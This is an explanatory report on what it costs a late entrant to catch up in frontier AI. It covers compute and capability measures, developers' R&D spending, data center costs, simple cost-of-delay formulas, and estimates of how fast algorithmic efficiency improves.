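# The cost of catching up in frontier AI: late entry, investment and the supply of chips

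## What does it mean to catch up in frontier AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable artificial intelligence models at a given date, and the few developers who make them. In 2026 the models are mostly large language models, which learn from text, code and images. They can write, program, do mathematics and carry out long tasks with little supervision. The frontier keeps moving. GPT-4, from the American company OpenAI, was at the frontier in March 2023, but models far behind today's leaders now easily outscore it.

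A late entrant is a company or country that starts or restarts serious work on frontier AI after others have taken the lead. People use "catching up" to mean several different aims, and waiting raises the cost of some and lowers the cost of others.

### How developers make a frontier model

A model is a very large set of numbers, its parameters, and training adjusts them until the model's answers improve. Most of the work comes before the final training run. Developers first train many smaller models to find out which methods and data still help at larger scale, and they use existing models to write synthetic data for later use. The final training run then takes weeks or months on thousands of chips and produces the model that will be released after post-training. In post-training, developers give the model tasks, often with checkable answers, and reward correct results. heise online's *AI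 Safety Report 2026*, an account of that year's International AI Safety Report, describes this stage as a growing source of improvement. After release, the developer has to serve the model to users, and every answer takes more compute. The term "compute" refers both to the work that AI chips do and to the stock of chips that can do it.

The final training run accounts for a small part of a developer's spending on research and development compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that it made up about 10 percent of OpenAI's in 2024, even counting post-training. The shares were 12 and 23 percent at Z.ai and MiniMax, two Chinese developers whose stock market filings disclose such spending. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. In principle, a late entrant could avoid some of this spending, because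 a developer that knows which experiments worked need not repeat the failures.

The inputs to frontier AI are compute, data and researchers, all of which money can buy. Denain and Wu's institute, Epoch AI, is a nonprofit that tracks AI development and supplies much of the public data on it. It has broken down the spending of three developers. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that compute made up about 70 percent of the American company Anthropic's spending in 2025. For the part of 2025 that their filings cover, compute made up 57 percent of spending at MiniMax and 62 percent at Z.ai, and staff made up 15 and 23 percent respectively. Compute spending includes some of the cost of data, since developers make synthetic data by running models. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper that urges the United States to stay ahead of China, calls access to chips the most important ingredient.

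### Measuring compute and capability

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the size of a training run is the number of FLOP it takes. GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25, or 21 trillion trillion. The largest run Epoch AI lists, for Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26.

The usual unit for a stock of AI chips is the H100-equivalent, named after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates it by dividing the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The peak figures come from specification sheets, and real performance can differ. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* (2026), the world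 had around 20 million H100-equivalents in the spring of 2026.

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a unit of compute. It rises as developers find better methods and data. The falling price of computing power is a separate trend. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that chip performance per dollar has risen about 49 percent a year since 2023.

Capability is harder to count. Researchers test models on benchmarks, standard sets of questions or tasks, but strong new models soon get nearly everything right on an old benchmark and the scores stop telling them apart. The index that Epoch AI describes in Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, or ECI, gets round this by combining many benchmarks into a single score. In simplified form, a model with capability C should score

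1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

on a benchmark of difficulty D. Here D is the capability at which a model gets 50 percent, and *a* is how steeply scores climb around that point. Epoch AI estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from all the results it has, so nobody has to decide by hand how much each benchmark counts. It set the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, has 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150. Only differences between scores mean anything.

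The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. These models work through a problem in writing before they answer. Models without that ability had been gaining about 6 points a year.

Developers can tune a model to the index's tests, and there is some evidence that the makers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, do so more aggressively. If so, the index makes followers look closer to the frontier than they are.

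### The main players in December 2026

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) counts as frontier developers both the companies with the most compute and those that compete on capability with less. The first group consists of five American developers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates of the compute each used at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents: about 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta Superintelligence Labs and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, the maker of Grok). The ranges are wide, and DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1 to 2.5 million. The leading Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (the Kimi models), Alibaba (Qwen), Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI (GLM), MiniMax and ByteDance (Doubao). Most release open-weight models, though Alibaba keeps its best ones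 closed.

Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei design most of the world's AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the American designs, and SMIC in China makes most of Huawei's. The fast memory that sits beside the processors comes mainly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. According to Epoch AI, Huawei is short of that memory and relies on an older generation of manufacturing. Shipments of American chips are growing very fast. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, Google's chip partner, shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s, more than OpenAI's entire fleet nine months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

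### Three aims that share a name

The most modest aim is to reproduce a capability that already exists. This gets easier over time because the target stays the same while methods improve, chips get cheaper and knowledge spreads. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* predicts that any capability that appears at the frontier will be widely available in less than a year. The price of using a model at a fixed level of performance also falls between ninefold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level.

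Staying a fixed number of months behind the leaders is different because the work never ends. A follower that wants to remain six months back has to improve as fast as the leaders do, which at the recent rate is about 14 ECI points a year. Its costs may be far lower than theirs at any given time, but they will keep multiplying if the leaders' costs do. This can still be good business, because a developer that is somewhat behind can compete by charging less.

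Drawing level means matching the best models available at the time, so a follower must improve faster than the leaders until it closes the gap. If the leaders keep up their recent pace of 14 points a year, a developer 7 points behind must gain 21 points to draw level in a year. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that knowing the leaders' secrets would not be enough, because a new training run might take three months. At the recent pace, the frontier moves 3.5 points in that time. The same essay argues that copying methods, or training on the outputs of stronger models, mainly helps a developer get near the frontier. To pass the leaders, it has to come up with better ideas of its own, faster than they do.

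Commentary often confuses these aims. The Next Web (2026) wrote that DeepSeek had shown in January 2025 that a Chinese developer could match Silicon Valley's best. DeepSeek's R1 scored 139.7 on the ECI, three points below o1, which OpenAI had released a month earlier. R1 did beat OpenAI's first reasoning models, which were four months old. It used perhaps a tenth of o1's training compute, though Epoch AI calls its o1 figure a guess. So DeepSeek had reproduced a new kind of model quickly and with relatively little compute, but it had not drawn level with OpenAI.

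The years since GPT-4 show how the costs diverge with delay. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of training compute for four models, with their scores.

| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |

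Waiting reduced the compute a company needed to match GPT-4, but increased what it needed to match the leading models. By December 2025 DeepSeek could beat GPT-4 by 20 points with a fifth of the compute. In March 2023 a training run the size of GPT-4's was enough to match the leaders, whereas in July 2025 xAI used 24 times as much compute for Grok 4 to come within a point of the best model then on sale. Some of this compute was probably wasted, since Epoch AI suspects that Grok 4 was inefficient for its size, and GPT-5 needed only about three times GPT-4's compute. Both estimates are speculative and leave out the compute used for experiments. OpenAI's total compute, which has to cover experiments and serving users as well as training, grew about seventeenfold in the two years to the end of 2025.

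### Months behind and chips behind

There are two common ways to measure how far behind a follower is. One is the lag, the time between a leader reaching a level of capability and the follower reaching it. For example, Epoch AI gives Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released on July 16, 2026, a score of 157.3 points. OpenAI had released a model with a slightly lower score, GPT-5.3 Codex (156.2), on February 5, and one with a slightly higher score, GPT-5.4 Pro (158.6), on March 5. Kimi K3 was therefore between 4.4 and 5.3 months behind.

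This estimate of the lag is less exact than it sounds. Kimi K3's true score could plausibly lie anywhere from 154.7 to 159.7, which alone shifts the estimate by months. The commentator scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, found the same lag from preliminary scores and pointed out that it only looks backward. A forward-looking measure is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. On the trend of that July, scaling01 expected Chinese models to equal Anthropic's Mythos Preview about 11 months after its release in April 2026. A change in either side's pace would upset that forecast. Release dates are also a poor guide to when a developer first had a model. Anthropic's staff had been using a version of Mythos Preview for six weeks before it came out.

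The other way is to compare resources at a single date. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI together. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

The same gap in chips can lead to a longer or shorter lag in capability. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, so a developer with a tenth of it has about what OpenAI had 20 months earlier, and would trail by that long if compute alone decided capability. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI. The difference has to come from getting more out of each chip, using the follower's own ideas or other people's.

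The two measures can also move in opposite directions. Leaders who buy more chips to serve more customers widen the gap in compute without necessarily getting further ahead. About half of OpenAI's compute went to serving users in 2025, a larger share than the year before. Epoch AI found that the gap in training compute between American and Chinese models had grown somewhat while the lag in capability stayed about the same.

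A follower's lag in months also depends on how fast the frontier is moving. When the leaders were gaining 6 ECI points a year, a follower 7 points back was 14 months behind. At 14 points a year, the same gap is six months. A follower could therefore have more than halved its lag after September 2024 without getting any closer in capability, even as its share of the world's chips shrank.

Money and chips do not shorten a lag by themselves. The Next Web reported that the United States outspends China on AI by 23 to 1, but that the number of AI scholars moving to the United States has fallen 89 percent since 2017. It argued that the spending buys hardware but not the people who turn it into capability. Meta is a clearer case. It had about a million H100-equivalents for frontier work at the end of 2025, yet its Muse Spark 1.2 of August 2026 scored 155.2, two points below Moonshot's Kimi K3 of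 the month before. The difference is within measurement error, but if chips alone determined capability, Meta's model should have scored well above Moonshot's.

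## What does a place at the frontier cost, and how fast is it rising?

Meta's position suggests that money is not enough to reach the frontier, but nobody has got there without spending a lot. Developers seldom publish what a model cost, so most public figures are outsiders' estimates, based on the number of chips, the hours they ran and prices at the time.

### The 2024 estimate

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) was the fullest early attempt to measure those costs. It estimated the cost of the final training run for 45 models released between October 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten largest by training compute when it came out.

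Their preferred method rests on the fact that a developer still owns its chips when a run ends. The run should bear only the value that the chips lost in the meantime, which is the amortized cost. Cottier and colleagues started from the purchase price of the chips, servers and networking, and assumed that hardware loses about 28 percent of its value a year as better chips appear. In simplified form,

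amortized cost ≈ value of one chip at the start × share of value lost per hour × chip-hours

where a chip-hour is one chip running for one hour. They then added the electricity. As a check, they also multiplied the chip-hours by what cloud companies charged to rent the same chips. This gave costs about twice as high on average, which they had expected, since large developers own their chips or negotiate private deals.

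The cost of a frontier training run had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016 under the preferred method, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.0 to 3.1, and by 2.6 a year under the rental method. The most expensive run of 2017, for Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, cost about $600,000, and GPT-4's cost about $40 million. Any single estimate could be wrong by a factor of three or four, but the trend is more reliable because it draws on dozens of models. Cottier and colleagues extended the trend and forecast that the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027.

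That forecast has held up well, and may even have been a little low. Nobody can check it against a published bill, but Denain and Wu use a formula that turns FLOP into dollars:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

This estimate assumes that training runs on H100-class chips, achieves 15 to 35 percent of their peak of 989 trillion operations a second, and costs $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. At those rates, Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP would cost between $0.6 billion and $2.8 billion. These are rental prices, so the amortized cost might be half as much, or $0.3 billion to $1.4 billion. Extending the trend of 2.4-fold annual growth from GPT-4 gives about $0.3 billion for July 2025, when Grok 4 came out. The true figure is probably toward the upper end of the range, because much of Grok 4's training was reinforcement learning, which uses chips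 less efficiently than the estimate assumes.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected spending to reach that level sooner. Cottier and colleagues cite him as saying that developers would probably spend close to a billion dollars on a single training run in 2024. According to Denain and Wu, OpenAI spent only about half that in 2024 on the final training runs of all its released models combined.

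### The rates in late 2026

Epoch AI's current figures, from November 2026, point to faster growth. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all. The cost of training is growing 3.5-fold a year.

The rise in cost is roughly what the growth in compute and the improvement in chips would imply. Chip performance per dollar has improved by 49 percent a year since 2023, so a developer that needs 5 times the compute each year needs 5 ÷ 1.49, or about 3.4 times the money. This agreement doesn't prove that all three figures are precise. The compute trend starts three years before the chip trend, and Epoch AI gives compute growth an interval of 4 to 6 times a year, which would mean costs rising by 2.7 to 4.0 times a year.

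Chips also get cheaper in jumps. Performance per dollar hardly moved until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Increasing computing power fivefold raised a developer's spending almost fivefold during the flat period, but only about two and a half times after the jump. A late entrant's bill therefore depends partly on whether it buys before or after a new chip generation arrives.

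The newer figure of 3.5 may be higher than the 2.4 of 2024 for several reasons. The earlier figure covers a longer period and the ten largest models at each date, whereas Epoch AI's compute trend follows the top five. Including models trained on Google's own chips, TPUs, also lowered the earlier figure. Google does not pay Nvidia's markup on these chips, and Cottier and colleagues had to guess what they cost to make. Without those models, costs grew 2.9 times a year, with an interval of 2.3 to 3.8, which includes 3.5. Over five years, costs rise 80-fold if they grow 2.4 times a year and more than 500-fold if they grow 3.5 times a year.

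The newer trend is least reliable for its last two years, because Epoch AI has little data on closed frontier models after early 2025. Grok 4 is still the largest training run it knows of. If compute had kept growing fivefold a year, a run about ten times that size should exist by now. A developer may have completed one without disclosing it, or final runs may be growing more slowly because developers found better uses for the chips. GPT-5 outscored Grok 4 with less than a seventh of the compute. Either way, the size of the largest known run is now a poor guide to the cost of competing, and total spending is a better one.

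### What the final run leaves out

Final training runs take only a small share of research compute, so even a correct price for the final run would be far below the price of entry. The table gives the amounts from which Denain and Wu calculated these shares. The research figures for MiniMax and Z.ai come from the accounts they published when they went public. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from the models each company had released, allowing three months between spending and release.

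| Company | Period | Research and development compute | Final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | about $500 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | about $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | about $27 million |

MiniMax looks the most efficient because final runs make up the largest share of its research compute, but that figure depends heavily on a video model, Hailuo 02. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12 percent, close to Z.ai's. That is a lower bound, because Denain and Wu could not also remove the research behind those models.

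Research compute thus cost between four and ten times as much as the final runs, well above what researchers assumed in 2024. When Cottier and colleagues estimated the full development cost of four models, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, they took total compute to be 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run. The two measures are not quite the same, because Denain and Wu count everything a company spends on research compute, including for models it never releases, and they count dollars rather than FLOP. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so a dollar spent on experiments buys fewer operations. Even so, a budget that covers only the final run plus a margin for experiments will be too small.

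Staff are a further cost. For the same four models, Cottier and colleagues estimate that pay for researchers and engineers, including shares, made up 29 to 49 percent of development costs, while electricity made up only 2 to 6 percent. Z.ai's final training runs over a year cost less than a tenth of what the whole company spent in the first six months of 2025, which was $312 million according to Epoch AI's tabulation of the accounts.

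A developer that buys its hardware must also pay for it upfront. GPT-4's training run used up about $40 million of hardware value and electricity, but the hardware cost about $800 million to buy. Most independent developers rent because it spreads out the cost, though someone still has to put up the $800 million.

### What the leaders spend

Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure has grown about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. Drawing on Anthropic's accounts, Josh You of Epoch AI puts it at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone (*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*).

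OpenAI started from a higher base. It reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026. Anthropic's bill was a little over 40 percent of OpenAI's in 2025, but its third-quarter pace of nearly $40 billion a year has closed most of that gap. A company can therefore catch up in compute from far behind, at least if its revenue is growing as fast as Anthropic's.

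Some of this money goes on serving customers, which is not really a cost of entry because a developer with few users can do without it. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers (Downing 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). A rival with no customers would therefore have had to spend more than $4.4 billion in six months to match Anthropic's research compute.

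The same figures allow another rough check on the billion-dollar forecast. If Anthropic devoted 10 to 23 percent of its research compute to final runs, as the three companies above did, it spent at least $0.4 billion to $1 billion on those runs in half a year. That total would cover several models, so it doesn't prove that any single model cost a billion. But spending has since risen steeply, and a billion-dollar run would now be in proportion to it.

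Part of the rise reflects higher prices rather than more chips. In the third quarter, Anthropic got $5.0 billion of its compute, about half of the total, under short-term commitments. The company said this compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute under multi-year contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Anthropic had also agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for xAI's Colossus 1, a data center with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Epoch AI thinks this price may include a large premium. Overall, rental prices for AI chips rose about 30 percent in the first months of 2026.

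The price per operation falls over the long run, but a newcomer who needs a hundred thousand chips next month has to pay the current market price. The leaders are trying to avoid this by booking years ahead. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem*, reports that about $448 billion of this falls due before the end of 2030, an average of over $100 billion a year.

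### The price of a gigawatt

The industry now measures its largest data centers by the electric power they can draw, and a gigawatt is about what a million American homes use. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the typical cost of a one-gigawatt AI data center at $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate.

Epoch AI's estimate is for an imaginary facility owned by a large American cloud company. It uses Nvidia's GB200 servers throughout and draws power from the grid, with a gigawatt for the computing equipment alone. The total cost is about $8.5 billion a year, including a return on capital and with the building cost spread over the life of the equipment. Most of this cost depends on how long the servers last. If they are worth replacing after three years, the yearly cost rises to about $13 billion, and if they last seven, it falls to about $7 billion.

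Electricity accounts for only about 7 percent of the yearly cost, or about $0.6 billion at the model's price of 8.3 cents per kilowatt-hour. A country with cheap energy may find it easier to get a large site connected and running, but it has little cost advantage if it pays the same price for chips.

Other estimates look different mainly because they count gigawatts differently. An earlier one from Epoch AI gives $44 billion per gigawatt of server power but closer to $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power, because cooling and other overheads use some of the supply. OpenAI's data centers had a total capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. At $30 billion per gigawatt, building the equivalent would cost about $57 billion. OpenAI did not have to raise that sum, because its cloud partners own most of the buildings and chips and recover the cost through rent.

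A company that can afford a gigawatt-scale data center still has to wait about two years for it to be built. If the company breaks ground in December 2026, it will start computing there in late 2028. By then, Meta expects to have opened Hyperion, a site with more than twice the capacity of today's largest.

### Can costs keep rising at this rate?

The compute that frontier developers use has been growing faster than the supply of chips, which is shown in the last two rows of the table. The figure for the world's total stock comes from Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*.

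| Quantity | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train frontier language models | 5 times | since 2020 |
| OpenAI's total computing power | about 4 times | 2023 to 2025 |
| World stock of AI computing capacity | 3.3 times | since 2022 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 times | since 2024 |

Growth in sales of new capacity has already slowed, from about sixfold in 2023 to 2.5 times a year. If sales keep growing at that rate, growth in the total stock of chips must eventually slow to about the same rate. Training compute can then grow faster than the stock only by using a larger share of the world's chips each year.

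The world's stock of AI chips could support a much larger training run than Grok 4's. If the world's 20 million or so H100-equivalents all worked on training for a year at a quarter of their peak speed, they would perform about 1.6 × 10^29 operations. Grok 4's run was about a third of one percent of that total. Even if the largest run's share doubled every year from there, it would take five years to reach 10 percent.

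Whole companies have much less room to grow, because they also need chips for experiments and for serving customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started at 20 percent and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's tripled, they would double their share in about two and a half years and hold about 80 percent of all AI compute within five. If the world's compute grew only 2.5 times a year, they would reach 80 percent in about three years.

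After that, the leaders could grow only as fast as the industry makes chips. For their computing power to keep quadrupling each year, with chips improving 1.49-fold per dollar, world spending on AI chips and data centers would have to grow about 2.7-fold a year. The large cloud companies have been raising their spending by about 70 percent a year. Epoch AI expected AI capital expenditure to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of the world's output. If it were $1 trillion in 2027 and grew 2.7-fold a year, it would pass $7 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI concludes that this could happen only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

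So the present rate of increase can probably last a few more years, but not a decade. A slowdown wouldn't lower the cost of entry, because even with flat spending the industry would go on adding chips and the leaders would keep the ones they have. A chip shortage in the meantime wouldn't necessarily make entry cheaper either, since the leaders would be bidding for the same chips and can afford to pay more.

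The supply figures may also overstate how scarce computing capacity is. They count 8-bit operations, but a chip running an AI agent spends much of its time moving data in and out of memory, and newer chips have improved faster at that work. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6 times. Reinforcement learning consists largely of running the model on tasks and scoring the results, so some of that gain should carry over to training.

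## How does a year of delay change the bill?

Delay makes it more expensive to match the frontier but cheaper to reproduce today's capabilities. The size of both effects depends on how fast the leaders raise their spending and how fast chip performance per dollar and methods improve.

### Access and performance

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how capabilities get cheaper and who benefits. In their model, money buys computing operations and operations buy performance:

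performance = f(h(investment))

The function h turns dollars into operations, and it improves as chips deliver more operations per dollar. The function f turns operations into performance, and it improves as developers find better methods. Together, these improvements can cut costs very quickly. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

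Pilz and colleagues call the falling price of a given level of performance the access effect, because it lets more developers reach that level. The performance effect is the rise in performance that a given budget can buy. Together, the two effects spread capabilities to more developers, but the biggest spender still reaches each new capability first. Suppose a large laboratory, a mid-sized company and a lone researcher each have a fixed budget, and none of them can yet afford a certain capability. As efficiency improves, the laboratory reaches it first, then the company, then the researcher. By then the laboratory has reached a better one.

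The basic model assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone benefits equally from better chips and methods, and that developers can use only the models they train themselves. None of these assumptions has held, and Pilz and colleagues relax all three later in the paper.

The leaders' budgets have grown severalfold a year, which gives them a bigger advantage than the basic model does.

Developers also don't all have the same methods. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design and data in 2019, but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tried to measure how much such secrets help. For 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, they related scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to training compute, release period and developer.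 Among smaller models, some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as others. DeepSeek came out only 2.3 times as efficient as the typical small developer, and Microsoft about 60 times. Models from the same company also differed a lot in efficiency.

At the frontier these differences mattered much less, and compute accounted for 80 to 90 percent of the best models' performance. That share may be lower now, since the data stop before GPT-5, which beat Grok 4 with far less compute. Still, the pattern suggests that a follower with clever methods can save a great deal when reproducing an old capability, but much less when trying to match the leaders.

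The third assumption does not hold, which helps the follower, because a company that only wants to use a capability can run an open-weight model or pay for a closed one. The bills below are for companies that want to train their own models.

### Three formulas

To put a price on delay, we have to let the leaders' budgets grow. Suppose that a frontier training run costs C today and that this cost grows by a factor of g each year. A dollar buys p times as much computing each year, and the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of a. After t years,

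cost of the frontier = C × g^t

Reproducing today's frontier model at that point will take only 1/a^t as many operations, and each operation will cost 1/p^t as much. So

cost of today's capability = C ÷ (p × a)^t

A follower that stays L years behind is always reproducing what the leaders had L years ago. That older model cost the leaders g^L times less than their current one, and its price has since fallen by a further factor of (p × a)^L. This gives

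follower's cost = leader's current cost ÷ (g × p × a)^L

The growth rates in the previous section give g = 3.5 and p = 1.49. The value of a is much less certain, but 3 is a common estimate. With these numbers, g × p × a is 15.6, so a follower twelve months behind pays about a sixteenth of the leader's bill. At seven months, roughly the average lag of Chinese models, it pays about a fifth.

The table works this through for a frontier run that costs $1 billion today.

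| What the developer wants to match | Cost today | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The frontier at that date | $1 billion | $3.5 billion | $12 billion |
| The frontier seven months earlier | $200 million | $700 million | $2.5 billion |
| The frontier twelve months earlier | $64 million | $220 million | $780 million |
| Today's frontier | $1 billion | $220 million | $50 million |

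The costs in the first three rows rise 3.5-fold a year, however far behind the developer is. An entrant that plans to stay a year behind and delays its start by a year will pay 3.5 times as much for its first model, but the model will also be much better. If the entrant needs only today's capability, the same delay cuts its cost by 78 percent.

An entrant could also refuse to let its budget grow, and pay in time instead. At these rates its lag increases by

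log(g) ÷ log(g × p × a)

years for each year that passes, or about five and a half months. After four years on a flat budget, a developer that started level would be almost two years behind.

The formulas cover only the final training run. The cost of experiments should change at the same rate if it stays in proportion to the final run, but researchers' pay may not. The growth rates are also averages, so a follower that rents chips when prices are rising, as they were in early 2026, will pay more than the formulas give.

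A slowdown at the frontier would help followers less than one might expect. If frontier costs only doubled each year, the bill for a follower seven months behind would grow more slowly, but it would be 28 percent of the leader's bill instead of 20, because the leader's costs would rise less in seven months.

### How fast does efficiency improve?

The figure of 3 for *a* is based on a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed to reach a given performance in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns by predicting text, halved every 8.4 months, or fell 2.7-fold each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold a year.

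Other methods lead to similar numbers. Mertens and colleagues found that improvements shared across the industry cut compute requirements 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or a little over threefold a year. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, studied the cost of running models rather than training them, and found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year. The decline was about threefold a year after they restricted the data to open models, to limit the effect of competition on prices, and removed the gains from cheaper hardware.

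The newest estimate is slightly lower. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four earlier results and gets 2.5, with a range of about 1.5 to 7.5. Tadepalli gives half the weight to the result for the cost of running models, because the paper is mainly about how cheaply AI could do research. One of the other three results is an improvement of only about 9 percent a year. Without it, the pooled figure would be 3.0.

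That 9 percent comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), and it counts only improvements that help equally at every scale. They retrained older kinds of model with and without particular innovations. Most of the progress came from two changes whose benefits grow with the size of the training run: the move from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, which today's language models use, and a better balance between model size and training data. In their experiments, a Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16.

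If most innovations work like this, a developer with a small budget gains less from each one than the formulas imply. It is hard to tell how much this matters to a late entrant today, because the entrant would start with a Transformer anyway and the experiments stopped at about 10^18 FLOP, millions of times smaller than a frontier run.

Several recent estimates are much higher than 3. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used a capability scale built from many benchmarks and found that compute requirements fell sixfold each year, with results from one- to fiftyfold across model families. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho raises the best guess to tenfold, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. This guess includes post-training, which the earlier studies mostly missed. Ho thinks better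 data, including data made by other models, may explain more of the progress than better algorithms.

Ho also calls the evidence "pretty shoddy." Researchers often don't know how much compute a model took, and benchmarks go out of date too quickly for anyone to follow them for long. Many estimates assume that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, which Mertens and colleagues' results contradict. Without that assumption, the pace in one of Ho's own estimates might be up to nine times slower.

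*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) comes closest to measuring what a follower needs to know, which is how quickly the minimum compute needed to reproduce a capability falls once somebody has reached it. Using models from 2023 to 2025, Scher found a median fall of 16-fold a year and a weighted average of nearly 60-fold. The results for individual capability levels ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold, so neither figure is very reliable. Scher expected a 20-fold fall over the following year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200.

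The AI researcher Rohin Shah objected that newer models are more likely to be tuned to the benchmarks. Many of them also do more computing when they answer a question, which training compute leaves out. Both problems make catching up look cheaper than it is. But Shah agreed that a factor of 3 was too low for a follower, and made a forecast that implied roughly a 13-fold fall by September 2026.

Followers can plausibly improve faster than the frontier, because they know a capability is achievable and can train on the outputs of models that already have it. This suggests using 3 for an entrant that works mostly on its own and something like 10 for one that learns from the leaders. The next table shows how much the choice matters.

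| Yearly gain in efficiency (a) | Yearly fall in the cost of today's capability | Bill at seven months behind, as share of leader's | Bill at twelve months behind, as share of leader's | Time lost each year on a flat budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3-fold | 25% | 10% | 6.4 months |
| 3-fold | 4.5-fold | 20% | 6% | 5.5 months |
| 10-fold | 15-fold | 10% | 2% | 3.8 months |

The uncertainty is tolerable for a close follower, which pays between a tenth and a quarter of what the leader pays. The uncertainty matters much more to someone waiting for an existing capability to become affordable, because in three years the price of today's frontier model would fall about 26-fold if a is 2 and 3,300-fold if a is 10.

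### The wait for a data center

So far the entrant has been able to buy computing on the day it decides to start. If it has to build its own gigawatt-scale site, it will wait about 2.1 years. Epoch AI measures the wait from the first visible clearing of land, which it finds in satellite images or permits, until the whole site can draw a gigawatt.

Individual sites vary widely around the average. Those that Epoch AI had tracked by late 2025 took between 1 and 3.6 years, using planned completion dates for unfinished sites. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, needed around two years and $32 billion. xAI reportedly built the much smaller Colossus 1 in 122 days after hearing that it would take two years.

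A newcomer will probably take longer than average. Epoch AI counts from when work on the land begins, so it leaves out the time spent finding a site, raising money and arranging a power supply. The sample also consists of American projects by companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, which had built data centers before.

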